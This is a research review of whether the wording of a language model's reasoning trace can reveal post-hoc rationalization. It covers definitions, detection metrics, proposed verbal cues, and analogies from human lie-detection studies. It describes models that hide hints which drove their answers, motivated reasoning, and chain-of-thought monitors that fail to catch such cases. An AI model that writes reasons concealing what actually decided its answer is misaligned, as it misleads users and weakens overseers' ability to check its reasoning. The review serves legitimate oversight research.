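# Can the wording of a model's reasoning reveal post-hoc rationalization?

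## What is post-hoc rationalization in a model's reasoning?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models now write out a series of steps before answering a question. This text is the model's chain of thought, and one written example of it is a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model squares the legs, adds the squares, takes the root to get 13, then sums the three sides and answers 30 cm. These steps would be a post-hoc rationalization if something else had already settled the answer and the steps only justified it. The text could be exactly the same whether or not the steps produced the answer.

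Models can come to write this way because a user tells them to think step by step or shows them worked examples, or because a developer trains them to. Models trained to do it are usually called reasoning models. Their developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, ran a small version of this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model. They told it to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections, collected 16 attempts at each question, and trained it towards the best-scoring attempt and away from the worst. They repeated this process ten times. The score depended on the behaviour they wanted, with a penalty for getting the layout wrong. Nothing in this method rewards reasoning for matching the computation behind the answer, and it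 is hard to see how it could. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an automatic scorer can use only the generated text.

People still have reasonable grounds for reading traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model that reasons in writing does more of the relevant computation in human language, where people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. This check is less reliable on tasks where the model merely tends to write out its steps than on tasks it cannot do without writing them. Researchers often trust traces more than this warrants. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% used a method or safety argument that depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

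Ordinary users also rely on the reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight AI answers to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong, and asked which were right. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of the correct ones, and people who also saw the full trace accepted 76.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their accuracy figures imply a milder effect, because acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to about 55%. Still, people who saw the full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust was correlated with agreeing with the model's verdict, and that the more they trusted it, the fewer flaws they noticed.

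The way reasoning is presented also affects how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats. The participants preferred reasoning laid out as plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought.

### Four descriptions of a trace

The definitions below all use one invented example. A user asks which is cheaper over a year, a phone contract at £20 a month or a £210 handset with a £4 monthly SIM. The contract costs £240, and the handset and SIM cost £258.

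Faithful reasoning is written reasoning that reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The model works out both totals, compares them, and answers "contract" because of that comparison. If the totals had gone the other way, the answer would have too. Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must make a difference to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on them (causal dependence), they must include everything important that drove it (completeness), and they must be good reasoning (soundness). Completeness covers only the parts that mattered, not every internal operation. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and write down its bad reasoning accurately.

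Post-hoc rationalization is written reasoning that justifies an answer already fixed by something else. Suppose the user adds that their brother, who works in the phone trade, strongly recommends the contract, and this remark alone determines the model's answer. The model writes out the same two totals, doesn't mention the brother, and answers "contract". The answer can also be fixed by something outside the question, as when the model has in effect memorized it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has determined before it writes the first word of reasoning.

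Motivated reasoning is reasoning bent towards a favoured conclusion. The idea comes from psychology, where the usual reference is Ziva Kunda's 1990 work. Suppose a shop has trained the model to sell handsets, and the model writes that owning a phone outright is worth a good deal, that £18 is nothing over a year, and that the handset is therefore the better buy. If this lopsided weighing produced the recommendation, the trace is both motivated and faithful. Howe and Carroll stress that a chain of thought can be a perfect record of the model's reasoning and still mislead its reader, because the reasoning itself was slanted. One of their models reasoned that it should write a racist essay because the essay would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

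Confusingly, *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses "motivated reasoning" in a second sense, to mean that a model switches to an answer hinted at in the question and then justifies it, usually without mentioning the hint. This is much closer to post-hoc rationalization in the sense above. A detector that works on one kind of motivated reasoning may not work on the other.

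Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer. In the phone case, the model is almost certain of "contract" from the start, but it still writes "let me look at the handset, that might work out cheaper". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure this as the gap between how early they can read the answer from the model's internal activity and how early a reader can tell the answer from the text. Performative and post-hoc reasoning overlap heavily, but they are different faults. A trace that opens with "the contract is cheaper, and here is why" may be pure rationalization, but it isn't performative because it doesn't present the answer as undecided.

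### Wrong, unsure and rationalized

If the model miscalculates £20 times 12 as £260, it concludes that the handset, at £258, is cheaper. The answer is wrong, but the reasoning is faithful because the miscalculation produced the answer. In the version with the brother, the answer and the sums are correct, but the answer didn't come from the sums. A reader who checks the arithmetic will find the error in the first trace but no problem in the second. Uncertainty is also distinct from post-hoc rationalization. A model that is unsure whether the SIM price includes tax may write "perhaps" throughout its trace while still using the trace to work out the answer.

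A little probability shows where the outside influence can get in. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the process into two stages. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer,

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R).

The model first writes reasoning R given the question Q, then gives an answer A based on both. A prior leaning B toward some answer can affect either stage, so the probabilities for the two stages become P(R | Q, B) and P(A | Q, R, B). If B affects only the answer stage, the model writes sensible reasons and then gives an answer that goes against them, which a careful reader may notice. If B affects the reasoning stage, the reasons themselves shift to fit the answer, and the answer may follow logically from them.

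Cox and colleagues pushed small models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activity, and saw two patterns in the reasoning that followed. Some traces gave true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which they call non-entailment. Others made up a premise to support the conclusion (confabulation), as when a model asserted that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Because these answers were wrong, the reasoning had to contain a false premise or an invalid step. When a model commits in advance to a right answer, it can defend that answer with true premises and valid steps, so neither pattern has to appear.

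The definition also depends on how the model would have answered without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin separate cases where a hint changed the model's answer from cases where the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. The traces can read alike in both cases, because neither contains the answer the model would have given without the hint. Researchers test for this by asking the question again with the hint removed.

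Omitting something from a trace is also weaker evidence of rationalization than it looks. In experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found traces that the models demonstrably needed to reach their answers but that still failed to inform a monitor, a second language model that reads and judges the trace. Rationalization cannot explain those failures, because the answers depended on the traces.

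### Is it lying?

Post-hoc rationalization is mostly not lying, or at least researchers can study it without settling whether it is. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins tells his guards that the man is in the cemetery, which happens to be where he is. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true, while someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not lied.

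Lying requires the speaker to disbelieve what they say, but rationalizing does not. In the phone example, both totals are true but give the false impression that they decided the answer, and a person who rationalizes may well share that impression. With a model, it is also unclear what "believe" would mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes generalized attitudes that even a thermostat could have without a mind, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In this thinner sense, one can say that a model's internal state favours one answer while its text presents the matter as open. The traditional definition also requires a lie to be addressed to someone, and it is doubtful that a trace is. For these reasons, evidence on how liars talk bears on rationalization only by analogy.

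### What the wording could tell, and how to score it

The question is how much a reader can learn from the wording of one trace about whether that reasoning produced the answer, without running the model again or looking at its internal activity. Readers often don't even see the full text. According to the vendor documentation that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed in May 2026, OpenAI gave users summaries of the reasoning and withheld the raw text, while Anthropic offered full, summarized or omitted reasoning, with a default that varied by model. A word like "perhaps" in a summary may come from the summarizer rather than the original reasoning.

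*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* states without qualification that a scorer that sees only the text cannot tell genuine reasoning from rationalization. This is true when a genuine trace and a rationalized trace have identical wording. But rationalized traces in general might contain some phrase more often than genuine ones do, in which case the phrase is evidence of rationalization. The strength of that evidence can be measured by counting how often the phrase appears in each kind of trace.

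The likelihood ratio does this most directly. It is the share of rationalized traces that contain the cue divided by the share of faithful traces that contain it. If a phrase turns up in 30% of the first and 20% of the second, the ratio is 1.5. Bayes' rule in odds form then says

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If one trace in five is rationalized, the odds of rationalization are 1 to 4. A phrase that is 1.5 times as likely to appear in rationalized traces as in others raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. A ratio of 4 would raise it to 50%, and a ratio of 10 to about 71%. The ratios for two cues can be multiplied together only if the cues occur independently within each group of traces. That is a strong assumption, because verbal habits tend to cluster.

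Many detectors give each trace a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen rationalized trace scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. If two rationalized traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the rationalized trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common rationalization is, so it is useful for comparing studies but not enough for deciding what to do about a single trace.

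F1 applies once the detector has a cut-off and flags some traces. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really are rationalized, recall is the share of rationalized traces that it flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 20 of 100 traces are rationalized, a detector that flags 25 traces, 15 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the base rate, and it can make poor performance look good. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the people who saw full traces did best at picking out correct answers, with an F1 of 0.658. Since half the answers were correct, accepting every answer without reading it would have given a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667.

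Psychologists more often report the standardized difference d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If rationalized traces average 12 hedges (words such as "perhaps" that weaken a claim) per thousand words, faithful traces average 10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 4, then d is 0.5.

To set findings on people beside findings on models, one needs to get from d to AUROC. Draw one trace from each group and subtract. If both groups follow normal curves with the same variance, the difference is also normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of the original standard deviation. The chance that it comes out above zero is

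AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the same relation solved for d. A d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56 and a d of 0.5 to about 0.64, so the hedge count in the example would rank a random pair correctly not quite two times in three. An AUROC of 0.9 needs a d of about 1.8.

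Word counts are rarely normally distributed. Many traces will contain none of a given phrase and a few will contain it many times, so converted values are approximate. Rice and Harris (2005), in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies*, add that d is strictly meant for scales with equal intervals. A judge's rating from 1 to 5 may not have equal intervals, but Rice and Harris think their table of equivalents still shows which of two effects is larger.

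## Which features of wording are said to give it away, and why?

Each of these scores requires a count, and two readers will get the same count only if they mark the same places in a text. The proposed cues are hedges, boosters such as "clearly", objections the writer mentions and then drops, steps that do not follow, disproportionate attention to the chosen answer, vague generalities, and second thoughts introduced with "wait".

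### Why a settled answer might show

Defending an answer is different from finding one. Someone who doesn't yet know whether the contract or the handset is cheaper has to price both, but someone who has already settled on the contract needs only reasons for it, and can skip the handset or mention it as a formality. If the true reasons aren't enough to support the answer, the defender has to add a step that doesn't follow or an invented fact. When Cox and colleagues steered models to wrong answers, a considerable number of traces had both faults.

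Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe the same difference in probabilities. They study a way of making training data in which a model sees a question Q together with its finished answer A, and writes reasoning R to connect them. The model draws its text from P(R | Q, A), whereas a model that has to find the answer draws from P(R | Q). To measure how strongly the answer steers the writing, they compare the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

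steering = average over words of [H(next word | Q, R so far) − H(next word | Q, A, R so far)].

H is entropy, which is high when many next words are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. Peng and colleagues describe the resulting style as "linear, confident, and non-exploratory". That would mean few hedges, few second thoughts and little discussion of alternative answers.

Much of their evidence for that style is indirect. Qwen3-8B's score on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after they trained it on such traces. They attribute the drop to the style it picked up, but also point out that the training data contained little comparable mathematics.

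Another of their results suggests that surface cues in general can mislead. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the trace shared slightly fewer distinctive words with the answer (40.2 on their scale, down from 41.9), so the text looked a little less dependent on it. But the steering score rose from 47.5 to 52.5, meaning the process of writing the trace had become more dependent on the answer.

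The argument also doesn't settle whether rationalization should make wording more confident or more hedged. A writer with a weak case might cover a gap with "clearly" or hedge with "arguably", so a researcher who doesn't commit to one prediction beforehand can read either word as a sign of rationalization.

### Hedges and boosters

Boosters are the opposite of hedges: they strengthen the writer's commitment to a claim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted both in the explanations that four models gave for their verdicts on moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Their hedge list includes "seems", "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and their booster list includes "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely". The score for a text is

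net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

They ignore a match if "not", "never" or another negative appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly cheaper" counts as neither a booster nor a hedge.

A plausible list of hedges can include words that don't act as hedges in a particular kind of text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" and found that none was a hedge. Most were verdicts, as in "your reaction is reasonable". They also left out "however" and "although", which organise a text without weakening its claims.

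Other researchers define hedges differently. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify hedges and told it to include "I think", "roughly", "often" and "typically". "Contracts often cost more" contains a hedge by their rules, but not by van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a single list of hesitation words that includes "maybe" and "perhaps" alongside "wait" and "actually", so a result based on that list can't show whether hedges or second thoughts were responsible.

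### Announced second thoughts

"Wait" is easy to search for but is sometimes an ordinary verb, as in "passengers wait ten minutes". *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore counts "wait", "but" and similar words only in the first three words of a sentence, where they are more likely to introduce a reconsideration. *SmartThinker* (2025) sorts such phrases by function into three groups: contrast and correction, checking, and deduction ("therefore", "it follows that"). The first group includes both "however" and "I made a mistake", although only the second is an admission of error.

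Salimi and colleagues use a stricter count, in which an announced self-correction qualifies only if the trace identifies a flaw and changes direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva record whether a trace contains a check of its own reasoning. They call the check strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict, and weak otherwise. Two people who rated 100 traces agreed 94.9% of the time on whether there was a check and 89.5% of the time on its strength. People can therefore apply the distinction consistently, but they are judging the wording of the check and can't see whether the model could still have changed its answer at that point.

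### Two kinds of concession

Grote, Lenke and Stede (1995), in *Ma(r)king concessions in English and German*, found one pattern behind words like "although". Fact A leads one to expect C, but fact B is a stronger reason to expect the opposite, so C turns out to be false. Speakers often don't mention B.

People use this pattern for different purposes. One is to persuade. The speaker grants an objection, perhaps before anyone has raised it, and insists that their own argument is stronger, as in "Although you would own the handset outright, the contract is better because it saves you £18". Another is to report something surprising, as in "although it was December, no snow fell". Grote and colleagues also describe a third, heading off a false inference, as in "the classrooms are small, though not unsuitable". A persuasive concession is a way of arguing for a position, even when it is sound, so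 finding one in a trace is poor evidence that the writer had an open mind.

The test for a hollow concession depends on the concession's purpose. One meant to persuade needs a reason why the objection loses. "Admittedly you would own the handset, but the contract is still the better choice" gives no such reason, so a reader should mark it as hollow. A concession is also hollow if its reason is so general that it would defeat any objection. Salimi and colleagues apply much the same test to rejected answers. They treat "Option B is incorrect" as an empty dismissal, and count a rejection only if it comes with a reason drawn from the case.

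A report of a surprising fact does not need B, because the speaker may not know why the expected thing failed to happen. The report is hollow if A gave no reason to expect C, as in "although the handset is black, it costs £210". It is also hollow if the surprise should have affected the argument but didn't, as when a model writes "although the shop advertises a sale, the handset costs more than last month" and then uses the price without checking it. A word list cannot distinguish these cases, because "although" introduces all of them.

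### Gaps, one-sidedness and generalities

An unsupported transition is a step presented as following from earlier steps that don't establish it. To mark one, a reader has to decide which earlier steps it rests on, and then whether they are enough. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had annotators make the first decision by drawing labelled links between the steps of a trace, such as "infer" from a premise to its result or "attack" from a claim to a later step that contradicts it. Two people labelled each of 31 traces, and their agreement on the links was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A language model made the second decision by judging whether the step was logically correct given only its linked premises. The links are hard to draw automatically, and the best model the researchers tried reached an F1 of only 0.65 against the human labels.

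A skipped step is a gap that one unstated premise would fill. "£20 a month, so £240 a year" leaves out that a year has twelve months, but nobody would find that suspicious. A usable rule is that readers may supply arithmetic and common knowledge but no facts about the case. Without an allowance like this, much ordinary prose would fail a strict test of whether one sentence entails the next.

One-sided elaboration means the trace develops the case for the chosen answer and treats the others briefly or not at all. It is one of the eight signals that annotators use in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). A simple way to measure it is to label each sentence with the answer it favours and compare the totals.

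A vague generality is a sentence that could appear unchanged in answers to many other questions. One can also measure how much a trace uses the specific facts that generalities displace. Salimi and colleagues break a question into its smallest facts, so "headache and vomiting" becomes two, and measure the share that the trace explicitly connects to its answer. Merely repeating a fact doesn't count.

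They also score the direction of reasoning, which looks like a more direct test for rationalization. A trace gets 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, and 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and then tests it against the evidence. But honest reasoning can also score 0, as when a doctor thinks "if this were measles there would be a rash" and then looks for one.

### What else produces the same words

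Hedges and "wait" also appear when a question is hard. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" at difficult steps, and used runs of these words as a signal to bring in a larger model. The link between these words and difficulty is partly a result of their method, because they compiled their word list from steps where a model had already detected hesitation or stagnation. Still, difficulty is a more obvious explanation for a cluster of hedges than a hidden motive is.

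Training can also change how often a model hedges and corrects itself. Salimi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with rewards for correct answers, for covering the facts, and for arguing from evidence to explanation. They did not reward hedges or self-corrections, because a model could too easily add empty doubts and staged corrections. Both still increased, hedges from 0.87 to 1.37 per trace and self-corrections from 0.69 to 1.09.

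A model may use more boosters and fewer hedges because of how the user tells the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote dilemmas in the third person, the models' explanations contained fewer hedges and more boosters, though the underlying conflict was the same. If Peng and colleagues are right that models learn a confident, linear style from traces written with the answer already available, a model trained on such traces may also write that way when it is still working out the answer.

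One-sidedness and persuasive concessions are normal in some genres. A model asked to take a stance on flag burning and give its reasons will write like an advocate. Lee and colleagues used prompts of this kind alongside maths and science questions, and found that the structure of traces grouped mainly by task and less by model. Comparing rationalized essays with faithful algebra would therefore mostly measure differences between the tasks rather than signs of rationalization.

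Missing steps and curt dismissals can result from trying to be brief. Zhao and colleagues warn that methods for shortening a model's reasoning may make it skip critical steps or prevent it from correcting itself. A writer may also drop an objection because it seems too minor to discuss. Some generalities are evidence. "Most patients with these symptoms have condition X" would fit into many diagnoses, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore it.

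### One trace, two histories

Suppose a small charity asks a model where to hold its fundraising dinner. The town hall costs £900 and seats 120, and a barn costs £600 and seats 80. Last year 85 people came. The user adds that the charity's chair loves the barn, and asks for a short answer. The model writes:

1. The charity has to choose between the town hall and the barn.
2. Atmosphere matters a great deal at any fundraising event.
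3. The barn has a garden and room for a band, so guests will probably stay longer.
4. Guests who stay longer give more, so the barn will raise more money.
5. Wait, I should check the capacity.
6. The barn seats 80, and 85 people came last year.
7. Admittedly that is a little tight, but the barn is still the better choice.
8. It is also £300 cheaper than the town hall.
9. Clearly, the charity should book the barn.

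Sentence 2 is a vague generality. Sentence 3 has a hedge, "probably", and sentence 9 has a booster. Under van Nuenen and Sachdeva's formula, they cancel out to a net stance of zero, the same score as a text with neither. Sentence 4 is an unsupported transition because it drops the "probably" and leaves out the possibility that a smaller room means fewer donors. Sentence 5 counts as a second thought under the rule about the first three words, but it isn't a self-correction by Salimi and colleagues' definition because nothing changes afterwards. Sentence 7 is a hollow concession, though a reader could argue that the £300 in sentence 8 is the missing reason. The word "also" suggests that the £300 is a separate point. The elaboration is one-sided too, since five sentences support the barn and none mentions that the town hall seats 120.

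In the honest history, the model starts with no preference, and the chair's opinion doesn't influence it. It decides based on the longer evening and the £300 saving. It checks the capacity and treats five extra guests as a minor problem, since a few people usually drop out, but it omits that reason because the user wanted a short answer. It uses "wait" and "clearly" out of habit from training.

In the rationalized history, the chair's opinion determines the answer before the model starts writing. Without that opinion, the model would have recommended the town hall, because the barn can't seat as many guests as came last year. Instead, it lists the barn's attractions, then mentions the one obvious objection and dismisses it.

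If the barn seated only 50, the first model would switch to the town hall, while the second would still recommend the barn and call it "a little tight". A reader can't tell from the nine sentences which model wrote them.

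## How well do words betray a lie told by a person?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, and in the laboratory they have the advantage of knowing who lied. In a typical experiment, a researcher tells some students to be truthful and others to lie, about an opinion or something they witnessed. Other people then judge the statements, or the researcher counts features of the wording. Lying differs from rationalizing, but no other field has collected as much evidence on whether a hidden process can be detected from what someone says.

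### Wrong cues or weak cues

People are bad at spotting lies. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, summarises the best-known synthesis, by Bond and DePaulo (2006). Across more than 24,000 judgments, people classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised about 61% of the true statements but only 48% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard. They also mistook about 39% of the true statements for lies, which gives a "lie" judgment a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (48% / 39%). If one statement in five is a lie, that judgment raises the probability that a statement is a lie from 20% to about 24%.

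Perhaps people look for the wrong things. When researchers asked people in 75 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, most said that liars avoid eye contact, which is a poor guide. Or perhaps the signs are so faint that nobody could do much better. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested these explanations against each other in four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of cues. Leaving aside anything the judge picks up from outside those cues,

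accuracy = G × R(lie) × R(judge).

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. R(lie) is how well the best combination of cues predicts lying, R(judge) is how well the cues predict the judge's verdicts, and G is how closely the judge's combination of cues matches the best one. A judge who relies on the wrong cues has a low G. If the cues are weak, R(lie) is low, and a judge using them can't score above it. With an R(lie) of 0.3, even a judge who weighs every cue correctly and consistently reaches an accuracy of only 0.3.

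*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, by Hartwig and Bond, concluded that people struggle to detect lies mainly because the cues are weak, and that they mostly react to the right cues, whatever they say about eye contact. Its analysis of what sways judges covered 66 cues in 153 samples and found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar. Someone who read a model's reasoning traces in the same way would take clumsy reasoning for rationalization, although a clumsy trace may accurately record how the model got its answer.

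Combining cues helps. In 2014 Hartwig and Bond published a meta-analysis of studies that combined several cues in one statistical rule, and these rules classified about two-thirds of statements correctly. If cues are independent and each follows a normal curve, their combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squared effects. Five cues with a d of 0.2 each give a combined d of 0.45, or an AUROC of about 0.62. Classifying two-thirds of statements correctly requires a d of about 0.86, or about nineteen such cues. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them. A rule also usually does better on the statements used to build it than on new ones.

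### What word counts show

DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 synthesis, *Cues to Deception*, covered 158 cues, including gestures, tone of voice and content. Most had no reliable link to lying. The median effect size was d = 0.10, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.53.

For wording alone, Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, pooled 44 studies in which software counted words in true and false statements. The studies had 11,680 statements between them, nearly all in English. The researchers averaged the results separately for each of 79 cues, and required at least four tests of a cue before including it. Their measure, g, is d with a small correction for sample size. These are the results that bear most on the proposed signs of rationalization, together with the largest reliable effect and the one for length:

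| Cue | More common in | Size of effect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | truths | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Exclusive words ("but", "except", "without") | truths | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Number of words | truths | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Negations ("no", "never") | lies | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Tentative words ("may", "seem", "perhaps") | truths | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Certainty words | no reliable difference | 0.06 | 0.52 |
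| Modal verbs | no reliable difference | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The values in the AUROC column hold only if it is known in advance whether each cue indicates lying or honesty. A detector that treated "perhaps" as a sign of lying would score 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers had predicted that liars would sound less certain, but *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* reports that they did not. If anything, truth-tellers used more tentative words, though the difference is tiny, if probably real (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.20). Hauch suggests that liars may avoid tentative words for fear of losing credibility, but notes that there is no direct evidence for this. The explanation would fit another finding by DePaulo and colleagues, that liars less often admit to having forgotten something (d = 0.42). Liars did use more tentative words in at least one study, ten Brinke and Porter's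 2012 study of high-stakes statements from real criminal cases.

DePaulo and colleagues found that liars seemed more uncertain (d = 0.30), but this was an overall impression based on voice as well as words. When they looked at tentative phrasing separately, liars' phrasing was less tentative, though this result came from only three studies and was not statistically significant. A trace has no voice, so its reader can't use the overall impression, which was the slightly better cue.

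The result for exclusive words is relevant to concessions, which "but" and "except" often introduce. The usual explanation is that lying takes mental effort and keeping track of exceptions takes more, so liars tell simpler stories. But counting words can't distinguish concessions that change the argument from those that don't. The evidence on vague generalities is also inconclusive. Liars used more generalizing terms, by 0.37, but the estimate rests on four studies with 93 statements in all, and its confidence interval includes zero.

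### Averages that hide reversals

An average near zero can mean that a cue is unrelated to lying, or that it works in opposite directions in different settings. For the word "I", Hauch reports an effect of only 0.06 over all the studies. But liars said "I" more often than truth-tellers when the subject was neutral (0.25) and less often when it was something bad (0.27), perhaps because people who have done wrong prefer "we". Liars also said "I" less in conversation (0.34) and more when nobody was responding to them (0.22). Someone who learned from conversations that liars say "I" less would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from written statements.

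The differences between liars' and truth-tellers' wording depended on how motivated the liars were and what they were talking about. Liars with no particular incentive to succeed gave shorter accounts than truth-tellers (effect size 0.47). The gap was smaller for highly motivated liars (0.18), presumably because they took more care. Highly motivated liars also used fewer words about seeing, hearing and feeling than truth-tellers, while unmotivated liars used more. Few studies had highly motivated liars, so these comparisons are tentative. Liars used more negative emotion words than truth-tellers when they told a story about themselves, but not reliably when they gave opinions or described other things.

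For someone reading a single trace, the moderator that matters most is the design of the experiment. Some studies compare a person's lies with the same person's truths, and others compare liars with different people who are telling the truth. In the appendices of Hauch and colleagues, the effect for tentative words is 0.19 in the first kind of study and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in the second. People used more negations when lying than when telling the truth themselves, but liars used fewer than other people who were telling the truth. The two groups of studies also differ in other ways, so the design may not fully explain these results. But a small shift in one person's habits could plausibly be hidden by the much larger differences between people. Someone who reads one trace without knowing how often that model usually writes "perhaps" has the same problem as researchers in the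 second kind of study.

Even the direction of an average difference between liars and truth-tellers can depend on which studies are included. *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the synthesis, pooled 13 studies and found that truth-tellers referred to other people more than liars did. In the later version, which pooled 44 studies, liars used slightly more second- and third-person pronouns than truth-tellers.

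### Why early results look too good

Some cues to lying have reported effects much larger than 0.1 or 0.2. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) show that many of these estimates may be greatly inflated, because researchers ran small studies, tested each cue only a few times, and published mainly positive results.

Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.1, and many researchers each test it on 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. A result is then statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. Most of the researchers find no significant effect and don't publish. The few who publish all report an effect more than six times its true size, and some report it in the wrong direction.

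Hauch looked for this problem in the 44 studies and thought it unlikely to threaten the conclusions. Larger studies did tend to find slightly smaller effects, as publication bias would predict. But published and unpublished studies differed on 12 cues, and the unpublished studies found larger effects for seven of them. Hauch's conclusion is compatible with Luke's warning, which is mostly about results like a single striking cue from one small experiment. A pooled estimate of 0.13 from 19 studies is too small to be inflated by much. The warning also applies to cues in traces, though anyone who can easily generate thousands of traces has less reason to use a small sample.

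### The word "Chicago"

Computer scientists have reported much better results than psychologists, often by using programs that learn which cues to use. A well-known dataset contains 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels by verified travellers and 800 fake ones by paid online workers. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier on the individual words in these reviews. It achieved an F1 of 0.88 on reviews it had not seen, and "Chicago" was one of the words that most reliably indicated a fake.

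Their explanation is that people inventing a stay tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city, while genuine guests write about the street, the bathroom and the price. A fake review of a Houston hotel would contain "Houston" instead, so the original city's name would no longer help identify fakes. When Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on hotel reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, one that scored broader habits, such as dwelling on brand and place names, did better than one that relied on the original words.

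The list of words that pointed to fakes also included "seemed", a hedge, and "definitely", a booster. Someone could therefore have used the same list to support either a theory that liars hedge or a theory that they overstate.

Four language models did poorly on the Chicago reviews when they had no hints about what to look for. They classified between 55% and 67% of the reviews correctly, and most of the reviews they flagged really were fake, but they flagged so few that their average F1 was 0.48. Qu and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which is too harsh. Still, the simple word counter, which had learned from other reviews of Chicago hotels, beat them all easily.

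The fake and genuine reviews also came from different people with different reasons for writing, and only the genuine reviewers had stayed at the hotel. A classifier may be picking up any of these differences. Similarly, a researcher who collects rationalized traces from one set of questions and faithful traces from another risks finding a word like "Chicago" that reflects the difference in questions rather than rationalization.

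### When belief and fact come apart

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that much of the earlier success came from accidents of this kind. They also wanted to separate lying from being wrong, since a lie can turn out to be true, as it did for Sartre's prisoner.

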